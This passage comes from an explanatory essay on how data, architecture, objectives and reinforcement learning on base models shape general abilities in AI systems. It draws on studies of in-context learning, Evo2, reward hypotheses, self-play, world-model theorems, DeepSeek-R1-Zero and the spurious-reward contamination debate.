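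These numbers apply to linear regression in eight dimensions. They cannot be used to estimate how varied a body of text must be, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in text.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, using 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared and then faded, even though the training loss was still falling and copying from the context would have solved every training example.

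Making the transformer deeper did not prevent the decline in in-context learning. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed it, but with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. The decline also occurred when the researchers replaced the drawings with numerical representations of words from LLaMA, a family of language models. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. If the decline also happened in language models, small models trained for a very long time could lose an ability they had already learned, with no sign of it in the training loss.

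Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, revised this account using a two-layer transformer. After in-context learning faded, they found a hybrid strategy and almost no pure memorisation. The model had learned each character's label but used it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. For example, if a character had label 24 in training, the model answered 24 even when the context attached 24 to a different character.

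The hybrid strategy also helped in-context learning appear, because both use nearly the same second layer. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence so that only in-context learning could work, training stalled for a long time. Training was fast once they inserted a second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. Training on data that reward only the desired ability can therefore be a slow way to produce it.

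In-context learning persisted when the context included an exact copy of the drawing the model had to label, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer trained this way. Language models may keep the ability partly because words in text repeat exactly, unlike separate drawings of a character. This is a guess, since the experiments used drawings.

Architecture also affects the balance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the Omniglot experiment with transformers that gain layers during training or apply the same layers several times. Both designs favoured in-context learning more than an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth did, though reusing layers sometimes weakened memorisation. When labels changed in every sequence, the designs differed in how early and how consistently in-context learning emerged, but not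 in how much they achieved.

Some newer work examines language directly. Transformers often learn in context through induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated pattern. If "Osei" followed "Dr" earlier, an induction head predicts "Osei" the next time "Dr" appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) predicts their emergence from two measures of the text: how often words recur, and how often a recurring word is followed by the same word as before. If four words recur in a passage and two of them have the same next word as before, the second measure is one half.

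The choice of examples also matters in fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with examples similar to the target did worse when later given less similar examples. With random or contrasting examples, the models copied labels from the context less as training went on, and in-weights or in-context learning replaced the copying.

### Architectures without attention

Chan and colleagues also trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on their bursty data. None learned in context, even after a wide search for good training settings, so in-context learning seemed to require a transformer as well as suitable data.

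Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested this with thirteen architectures, including three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks, Mamba and two transformers. They started with three tasks that a model could solve only by using the examples in its input, such as recalling which number had followed a given letter. All thirteen architectures learned the easier versions of these tasks.

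The results were more mixed on Omniglot, where a model could memorise instead of learning in context. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences. When half the sequences were bursty, one transformer and Hyena, a design without attention, strongly favoured in-context learning. When 90 per cent were bursty, the other transformer, Mamba and two more designs without attention learned in context consistently. Even when every sequence was bursty, seven architectures usually memorised, including all the recurrent and convolutional networks.

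The best runs differed from the averages, with in-context learning appearing at least once in twelve of the thirteen architectures. All three recurrent networks learned in context at least once, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' result, but the researchers attribute this to lucky training settings. RetNet, a modern alternative to the transformer, succeeded in only two of 108 runs. These experiments establish the first section's existence claim for nearly every architecture, but its robustness claim only for some. The networks for the artificial tasks were tiny, most with about half a million weights or fewer, so success rates could differ in large models.

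In-context learning may not require a neural network. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, showed mathematically and in simulations that systems of chemical reactions can do it. These systems compare the whole input with several stored patterns at once, whereas attention compares parts of the input in pairs. This widens the range of possible mechanisms, but the researchers did not build a physical system, and their work provides little evidence about how often such a mechanism would arise by itself.

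### Learning from genomes

In Omniglot experiments, researchers arrange the training data to encourage or discourage in-context learning. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in Evo2, a family of models that other researchers had trained to predict the next letter of DNA (A, C, G or T). The largest Evo2 model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

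Breslow and colleagues used the AI coding model GPT-5-Codex to generate 100 rules for changing a string of eight binary digits into another, such as reversing the string or swapping every 0 and 1. They checked that the rules were correct and that no two were equivalent. They gave the tasks to Evo2 with 0 and 1 written as two random DNA letters. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of language models, with 0 and 1 written as two random decimal digits. The models saw up to 128 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string.

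With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40 per cent of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion weights, was right almost 35 per cent of the time. Both families improved by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples. They also did better than a method that always gives the most common answer among the examples, so they had learned to use the new string.

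Evo2's training data consist of long sequences of a few repeated letters, which resemble the test, whereas long strings of two digits are rare in text. Qwen3 failed completely at swapping the two digits in this unfamiliar format, but its performance rose sharply when Breslow and colleagues tried prompts with ordinary 0s and 1s. They therefore do not conclude that Evo2 is better at in-context learning.

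The experiment shows that in-context learning does not depend on human language. It leaves open whether any large body of data would be enough, because DNA, like language, contains repeated sequences and long-range patterns, and Breslow and colleagues accept that natural data of many kinds may share the properties that matter. They could not vary Evo2's training data to test this. Evo2 also contains some attention layers, so its success is not evidence about architectures without attention.

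### Whether language models inherit their intelligence

Language models also have the advantage that intelligent beings wrote their training data. According to the inheritance argument, their intelligence comes from that data. Text records the products of human thought, including proofs, plans, explanations and corrected mistakes. A network that learns the patterns in text also picks up ways of reasoning that people have already worked out. Training would then transfer intelligence from people to machines, and the success of language models would be little evidence about whether the same amount of optimisation could produce intelligence from data without intelligent authors, such as weather records.

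The usual reply, which Gwern makes in his case for scale, is that prediction forces a model to learn the processes that produced the text. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a few thousand multiplication problems such as "347 × 86 =" can reduce its loss further by learning to multiply. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly describe text as an incomplete record of human thought and of the world, and argue that predicting it pushes models to learn the computations needed to continue it coherently.

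Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" without factorising anything, but a model that reads from left to right must find the factors of 8,633 to predict the rest. A perfect predictor would therefore need abilities that the author did not use. Real models are far from perfect, though, and examples like this contribute so little to the average loss that training may never teach them to factorise.

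This reply is convincing against the claim that language models only repeat stored answers. It is weaker against the claim that they need text from intelligent authors, because a model can learn to multiply from such sums only if somebody has written them. Both arguments can be right if models do develop real abilities but develop them only because human text contains so many problems that require them.

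### Training on data without an author

If the structure of text matters more than its human origin, artificial data with enough structure should replace some of the text used in training. Lee, Han and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, grids of cells that all change together, each according to its neighbours' states. Each grid had 144 cells, each cell had ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule for how they changed. Every sequence had a new rule, so a transformer had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers discarded sequences that a compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable.

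They trained transformers on 164 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The artificial data reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 4 to 6 per cent in most experiments. As a first stage of training, it worked better than ten times as many tokens of text. Reasoning improved less. On school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

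Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that the gain depends on the networks' starting weights. With the original settings, they reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement. When they used much smaller starting values for the numbers that represent each token, both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, which eliminated the difference between them. Starting weights had similarly misled researchers in the LeNet comparison of guess-and-check with SGD.

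They then tested whether it helps to spend part of a fixed compute budget on data other than text. They tried cellular automata, nested brackets, an artificial task of looking up names, and human-written computer code. None gave a lower loss on text than spending the whole budget on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them many times. When they used extra compute for the artificial data, cellular automata and brackets did help models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not models that had one billion. The models also lost much of what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on text.

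These results are evidence against using artificial data as a substitute for text, at least the kinds tested so far. The fixed-budget experiments used models with up to 881 million weights, and Lee, Han and colleagues used models with up to 3 billion, so artificial data may still help at larger scale. The longest run by Lee, Han and colleagues also used 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times the amount of artificial data. Neither study shows what a model could do without human text.

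Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick restricted the text instead of replacing it. They trained models with about 33 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would typically know. Most of their architectures suddenly improved at using earlier words to predict later ones, so this ability does not require specialist knowledge or a large vocabulary. However, most of the models failed to follow the new pattern when given examples that used "sad" for happy events and "happy" for sad ones. The stories are also an indirect product of human text, because language models wrote them.

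Evo2 remains the clearest case of a general ability that arose without human text. Training its largest version took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 70 per cent of the compute used for the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. A model can therefore become able to learn simple rules from examples without training on text written by intelligent authors. However, the tests did not cover the longer reasoning that people use language models for.

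Human intelligence evolved without any text, so learning from human text cannot be necessary in principle, but it may save a lot of computation. Cotra estimated that evolution took about 10^41 operations, some 3 × 10^16 times what the Qwen3 model used. That ratio is a very loose guide to the value of human text, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and the Qwen3 model does not match human intelligence. But if human text accounts for even a small part of the saving, an optimiser without it could need far more compute than any developer has.

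## Changing the objective

Natural selection produced human intelligence by rewarding reproduction, without rewarding intelligence for its own sake. Language models acquire their abilities from a very different objective, predicting text. If objectives this different can both produce general abilities, perhaps any sufficiently demanding objective would.

### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, defend a version of this idea. All four researchers worked at DeepMind, and Sutton was one of them. They consider an agent that repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. Their argument has four steps:

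- A single reward can express a wide variety of goals.
- Some environments, such as the natural world, are so complex that an agent needs many abilities to earn a high reward.
- Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore exhibit those abilities.
- A powerful agent that learns by trial and error in such an environment will acquire them in practice.

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel that acts to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. The researchers think the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology and found a company.

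Bacteria are an awkward case for this argument. They live in the same natural world as squirrels, under the same selection for reproduction, and they thrive without brains. A defender can reply that bacteria do not maximise their reproduction, because a cleverer organism could do better. But this reply limits the argument to the highest possible reward, which a real optimiser may never come near.

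In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat objected that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much. In his view, its defenders offer no specific evidence and only repeat that the abilities we observe are consistent with it. The squirrel example does have this weakness. Anyone can describe how an existing ability helps to earn a reward, but this does not predict which abilities a new agent will develop.

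Even on Silver and colleagues' account, a demanding objective needs a suitable learner. They separate their claim about what maximises reward from their claim about learning, which they call a conjecture, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They write that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its inductive biases, and that learning fails in some artificial environments.

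### Objectives without a path

An objective can reward an ability highly and still give a learner no way to reach it. If a lock with a 20-digit code gives no sign until the whole code is right, a thief may have to try 10^20 codes. If it clicks at each correct digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per digit, or 200 in all. Similarly, in the Avida experiment, the hardest operation evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler ones.

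Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward. It can learn to estimate its future reward from what it observes now, which gives it feedback long before the reward arrives. It can also learn to predict its observations, or learn by watching other agents. This is a good reply, but it implies that the reward alone may not be enough for learning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that there are patterns of behaviour that no practical reward can produce. His example is a young bird learning to sing. The obvious approach is to reward it more for singing better. But the same reward also affects how the bird divides its time between singing and finding food, so a bird that already sings well might sing when it ought to eat. One solution is to give the part of the brain that controls the song its own reward, but then the result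 again depends on how the learner is designed.

An objective can also lead a search in the wrong direction. Suppose robots in a maze are scored by their final straight-line distance from the exit, and a dead end runs almost up to the exit. If the correct route first leads away from the exit, selection favours robots that enter the dead end and eliminates those that start along the correct route. Researchers call such an objective deceptive.

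In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reported an experiment with mazes of this kind. They evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots, and compared selection for closeness to the exit with a method they called novelty search. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. Its score is the average distance from the robot's final position to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations:

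novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_*k*)/*k*.

If *k* is 2 and the nearest robots finished 1 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2 metres. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there gets a low novelty score, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit did so in only 3.

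The experiment shows that making an objective more direct can make success less likely, but not that novelty is enough by itself. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by their final positions, and a small maze has a limited number of distinct places to finish. If they had compared wheel movements instead, a robot could have kept scoring as novel by spinning in new ways. When they opened the outer wall of a maze, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search rarely found the exit either.

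### Self-play and hide-and-seek

Competition can supply the intermediate steps that a distant objective lacks. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. When both sides are equally likely to win, the result of a game carries one bit of information. If a beginner has a one per cent chance of beating a champion, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the champion nearly always wins.

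DeepMind trained AlphaZero through self-play, rewarding it only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Its Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, starting from random play and using no human games. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these by maximising wins. The same method worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

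This is good evidence that one simple objective can produce many abilities within a game. But nothing in Go rewards a player for understanding language or recognising a cat. The engineers also gave AlphaZero the rules, so it could simulate moves perfectly, and the full position was always visible. The same method worked for chess, but it required training a separate program from random play, and each program could play only the game it was trained on.

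Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used a less restricted game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when the seekers could not see them, and seekers earned it when they could see the hiders, but neither team was rewarded for using tools.

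The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by keeping the ramps out of reach. Baker and colleagues found six phases of strategy, each putting new pressure on the other team. They call this an autocurriculum because the agents' own competition generates progressively harder tasks. Intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring, led to behaviour less related to skills that people use.

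Even so, the hiders needed more than 100 million games to learn to protect their shelters from ramps. A child can think of this after playing a few times, though the child starts with a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience with objects. The pressure to invent also ran out, because the area contained only a few kinds of object and the agents could do only a few things with them, which limited the strategies they could find. Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek had prepared the agents for other tasks, such as counting objects and remembering where they were. It helped with some of these, but not dramatically.

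Both cases therefore support the claim that the abilities a system develops depend on what its environment requires. They also show that an environment requiring general intelligence is hard to build, because a simulated world contains only what its designers put there.

### What a general agent must contain

Whatever objective produced them, all general agents might have a world model, a way of predicting how the environment will respond to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned one. Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require a world model, because an agent can observe the world directly.

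In their setting, the environment is always in one of a number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the largest number of sub-goals in any of them. The theorem makes three sets of assumptions:

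- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the complete state, and it does not choose its actions at random.
- For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

It follows that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate each *P* with an error of at most

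√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose *P* is 0.3 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible, so δ is 0.1. The error in the agent's estimate of *P* is then at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 100, and at most 0.007 for a depth of 10,000. At a depth of 10,000, even an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible chance must contain an estimate within about 0.02 of *P*.

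The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. It meets its goal if it moves left and the door then opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or if it moves right and the door then opens more than *r* times. The robot's first move shows which result it is aiming for.

The best first move is right when *r* is 2, because the door will probably open more than twice, and left when *r* is 3, because it probably won't open more than three times. An observer who knows only that a perfect robot switches between 2 and 3 can work out that the door opens on between 26 and 36 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the robot switches between 29 and 30, which narrows the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. A less successful robot may choose wrongly when the two results are almost equally likely, so its switch gives a wider range.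 By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole model.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose a robot has one push to get through either of two doors and always picks the one more likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened on 90 and 10 per cent of pushes or on 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer anything definite about any single probability from such an agent's choices, however well it performs. An objective that rewards only the next step may therefore never require a world model.

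Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth *n*.

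Later proofs need weaker assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For these partly random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes good performance only on average over a set of goals. He stresses that the set of goals determines what the agent must represent, because no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

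An agent that must cope with changes to its environment needs more knowledge. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent which does well under a wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate model of causes and effects. Richens and colleagues give the example of two things in the environment that always change together. An agent can often pursue its goals without knowing which one causes the other, but if somebody interferes with one of them, the agent will need to know which is the cause.

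These results hold for any architecture and any training method, so they are evidence that general agents would converge on some of the same knowledge. But they all assume an agent that is already competent. They don't show that an objective will produce such an agent, or how much compute that would take. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They prove only that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model. The agent may not use that information to plan, so it may be unable to apply it to a new kind of task.

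The theorem's assumption of competence is demanding. AlphaZero is trained only to win, but to meet the theorem's conditions, a Go program would also have to do well at goals such as losing by exactly ten points or placing a stone in every corner before capturing anything.

However, the proof uses only a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues infer that, to learn a few simple tasks, an agent might need enough knowledge of the world to handle any task in principle. If so, many different training objectives might lead to the same general knowledge. Nobody has yet identified such a set of tasks for the real world, which has too many states to list and which no agent can observe completely.

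### Training agents with world models

Engineers can also make prediction part of the objective, so that an agent does not have to learn a world model from reward alone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) attributes the growing interest in this approach to advances in video generation, robotics and language models. It also warns that researchers use "world model" for very different things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions as well as observations. A video generator may produce convincing scenes without predicting the effects of actions accurately enough for planning, so progress on one kind of world model is weak evidence about another.

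Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a model of their environment and then practise using its predictions. In 2025 its developers reported that the third version had learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes many steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks. However, the agent trained separately for each kind of task, and in Minecraft its designers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so it received feedback on partial progress.

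Other developers try to make the supply of tasks open-ended, so that an agent never runs out of new things to learn. In November 2025 Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games and can also practise in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates. A language model proposes tasks and scores its attempts. This removes some of the limits of hide-and-seek, where the designers had to supply every object. But SIMA 2 relies on Google's language model Gemini for its reasoning, so we can't learn from it what open-ended training would produce without human text.

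### Learning from experience or from text

Sutton thinks predicting human text is the wrong objective for reaching general intelligence. *Reward is enough*, which he co-wrote, argues that learning from a fixed dataset can solve only problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. Even many recordings of squirrels collecting nuts would not teach an agent to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts can test its beliefs, discover which gaps in its knowledge matter and find behaviour that no person has shown it.

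Silver and Sutton developed this case in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data are running out in important fields, and that future agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards from the environment instead of from human judgements. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In an interview later that year, Sutton added that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal to make one action better than another.

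In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will in many ways have more in common with MuZero than with language models. MuZero is a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told how its moves would change the position. But Byrnes strongly disagrees with them about safety, because he thinks nobody knows how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

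Others replied that training on text prepares a model to learn from experience. After interviewing Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, since a model trained on text has a much better starting point for learning from rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that animals do not start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared its brain, and he described training on text as a crude substitute for that preparation. Silver and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021 about a newborn gazelle that has to escape a lion before it has time to learn how.

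AlphaProof fits these replies as well as it fits Sutton's argument, because its experience began with human proofs. Language model developers already combine the two objectives, and the lock example roughly illustrates why training on text first helps. An agent that chooses each of 20 digits at random opens the lock about once in 10^20 attempts. If training on text lets it get each digit right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

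## Reinforcement learning on different base models

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least sometimes, so its results should depend on the base model. Researchers can test this by giving different base models the same training.

### How checked answers train a model

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code that must pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each training step has four parts:

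- The model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
- A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The program works out each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average for that question.
- An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

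In GRPO, the method that EGGROLL competed against, the advantage is

(reward − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87. If none or all of the answers are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

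A base model therefore needs some minimum chance of success. One large run, described below, had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, about 15 per cent of the groups of 16 will contain a right answer, which is enough to start learning. If the chance is one in a million, the whole run will produce about five right answers on average. If it is one in a billion, the run has about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing any. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

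### Long reasoning in R1-Zero

The run with 5.3 million answers produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model with 671 billion weights and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7 per cent.

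The model's answers also grew steadily longer. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly used "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues had not rewarded length or these habits, so the changes arose because they led to more correct answers.

Only this last stage of training relied on reward alone. The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its training data included many examples of reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the reinforcement learning used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as the earlier training.

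To test whether the model had copied its reasoning from other AI systems, Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, while the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions solved 7.9 per cent. Long reasoning can therefore arise without examples from earlier reasoning models, though the experiment does not show that it can arise without human mathematical writing.

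### Why some base models improve more

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model must be large enough. However, Qwen2-Math-7B also improved with only 7 billion weights, perhaps because its specialised mathematical training made up for its size.

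*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained both on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

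The researchers traced the gap to four behaviours: checking results, backtracking after a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training, and its performance improved as it checked and backtracked more.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or overtook Qwen during reinforcement learning. It did equally well when the solutions showed the habits but reached wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. Llama also caught up with Qwen after extra training on web pages about mathematics selected for these habits.

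In this experiment, the base model largely determined how much reinforcement learning achieved, but the missing habits were easy to teach. A larger model would not necessarily have had them, since Llama-3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many weights, still seldom backtracked. But the evidence comes from one game and two model families, so other tasks may depend on other habits.

The base model also affects how training on one subject changes performance on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, so this difference may come from that tuning as well as from the base models.

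### Gains from random rewards

If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have a positive advantage, so on average the rewards don't push the model towards right answers. Yet according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math could become much more accurate after training with random or incorrect rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and so did rewards for matching a wrong answer the model often gave. The same rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

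Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even a meaningless update helps, or it might have seen the test problems in its training data (contamination). To test for contamination, they gave each model the first 60 per cent of each problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model could complete any.

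They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is good evidence for contamination, because general mathematical ability should have helped on the new problems too. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than novelty, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of contamination.

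Formatting explains another part of the apparent gains. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows who is speaking. The Qwen base models scored much worse with their official template than without it. Reinforcement learning can raise such a model's score just by adapting it to the template, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to this effect.

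*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation based on clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. According to this account, clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens. The researchers believe Qwen had not seen their training data before, but this would not rule out contamination of the test problems, which is Wu and colleagues' concern.

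*Spurious Rewards Paradox* links certain layers of the network to retrieving memorised answers. However, it treats a question as contaminated if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, so its tests partly assume that contamination caused the improvement.

These results weaken any claim about reinforcement learning that rests only on Qwen2.5's scores on old mathematics tests. Memorised answers do not explain Gandhi and colleagues' results, since they could not have helped Llama catch up after it had trained on wrong solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also solved 75 per cent of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition held after its training.

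### One attempt or many

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

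Researchers don't know *p*, so they collect *n* answers, count the *c* right ones and calculate the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* include at least one right one. If 2 of 10 answers are right, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and on each attempt the base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving the first and a 2 per cent chance of solving the second. Its pass@1 is 6 per cent. With 256 attempts it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7 per cent. Training then raises the chance of solving the first problem on each attempt to 80 per cent but lowers the second to 0.01 per cent. Pass@1 rises to 40 per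 cent, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts is now 2.5 per cent, so pass@256 falls to about 51 per cent.

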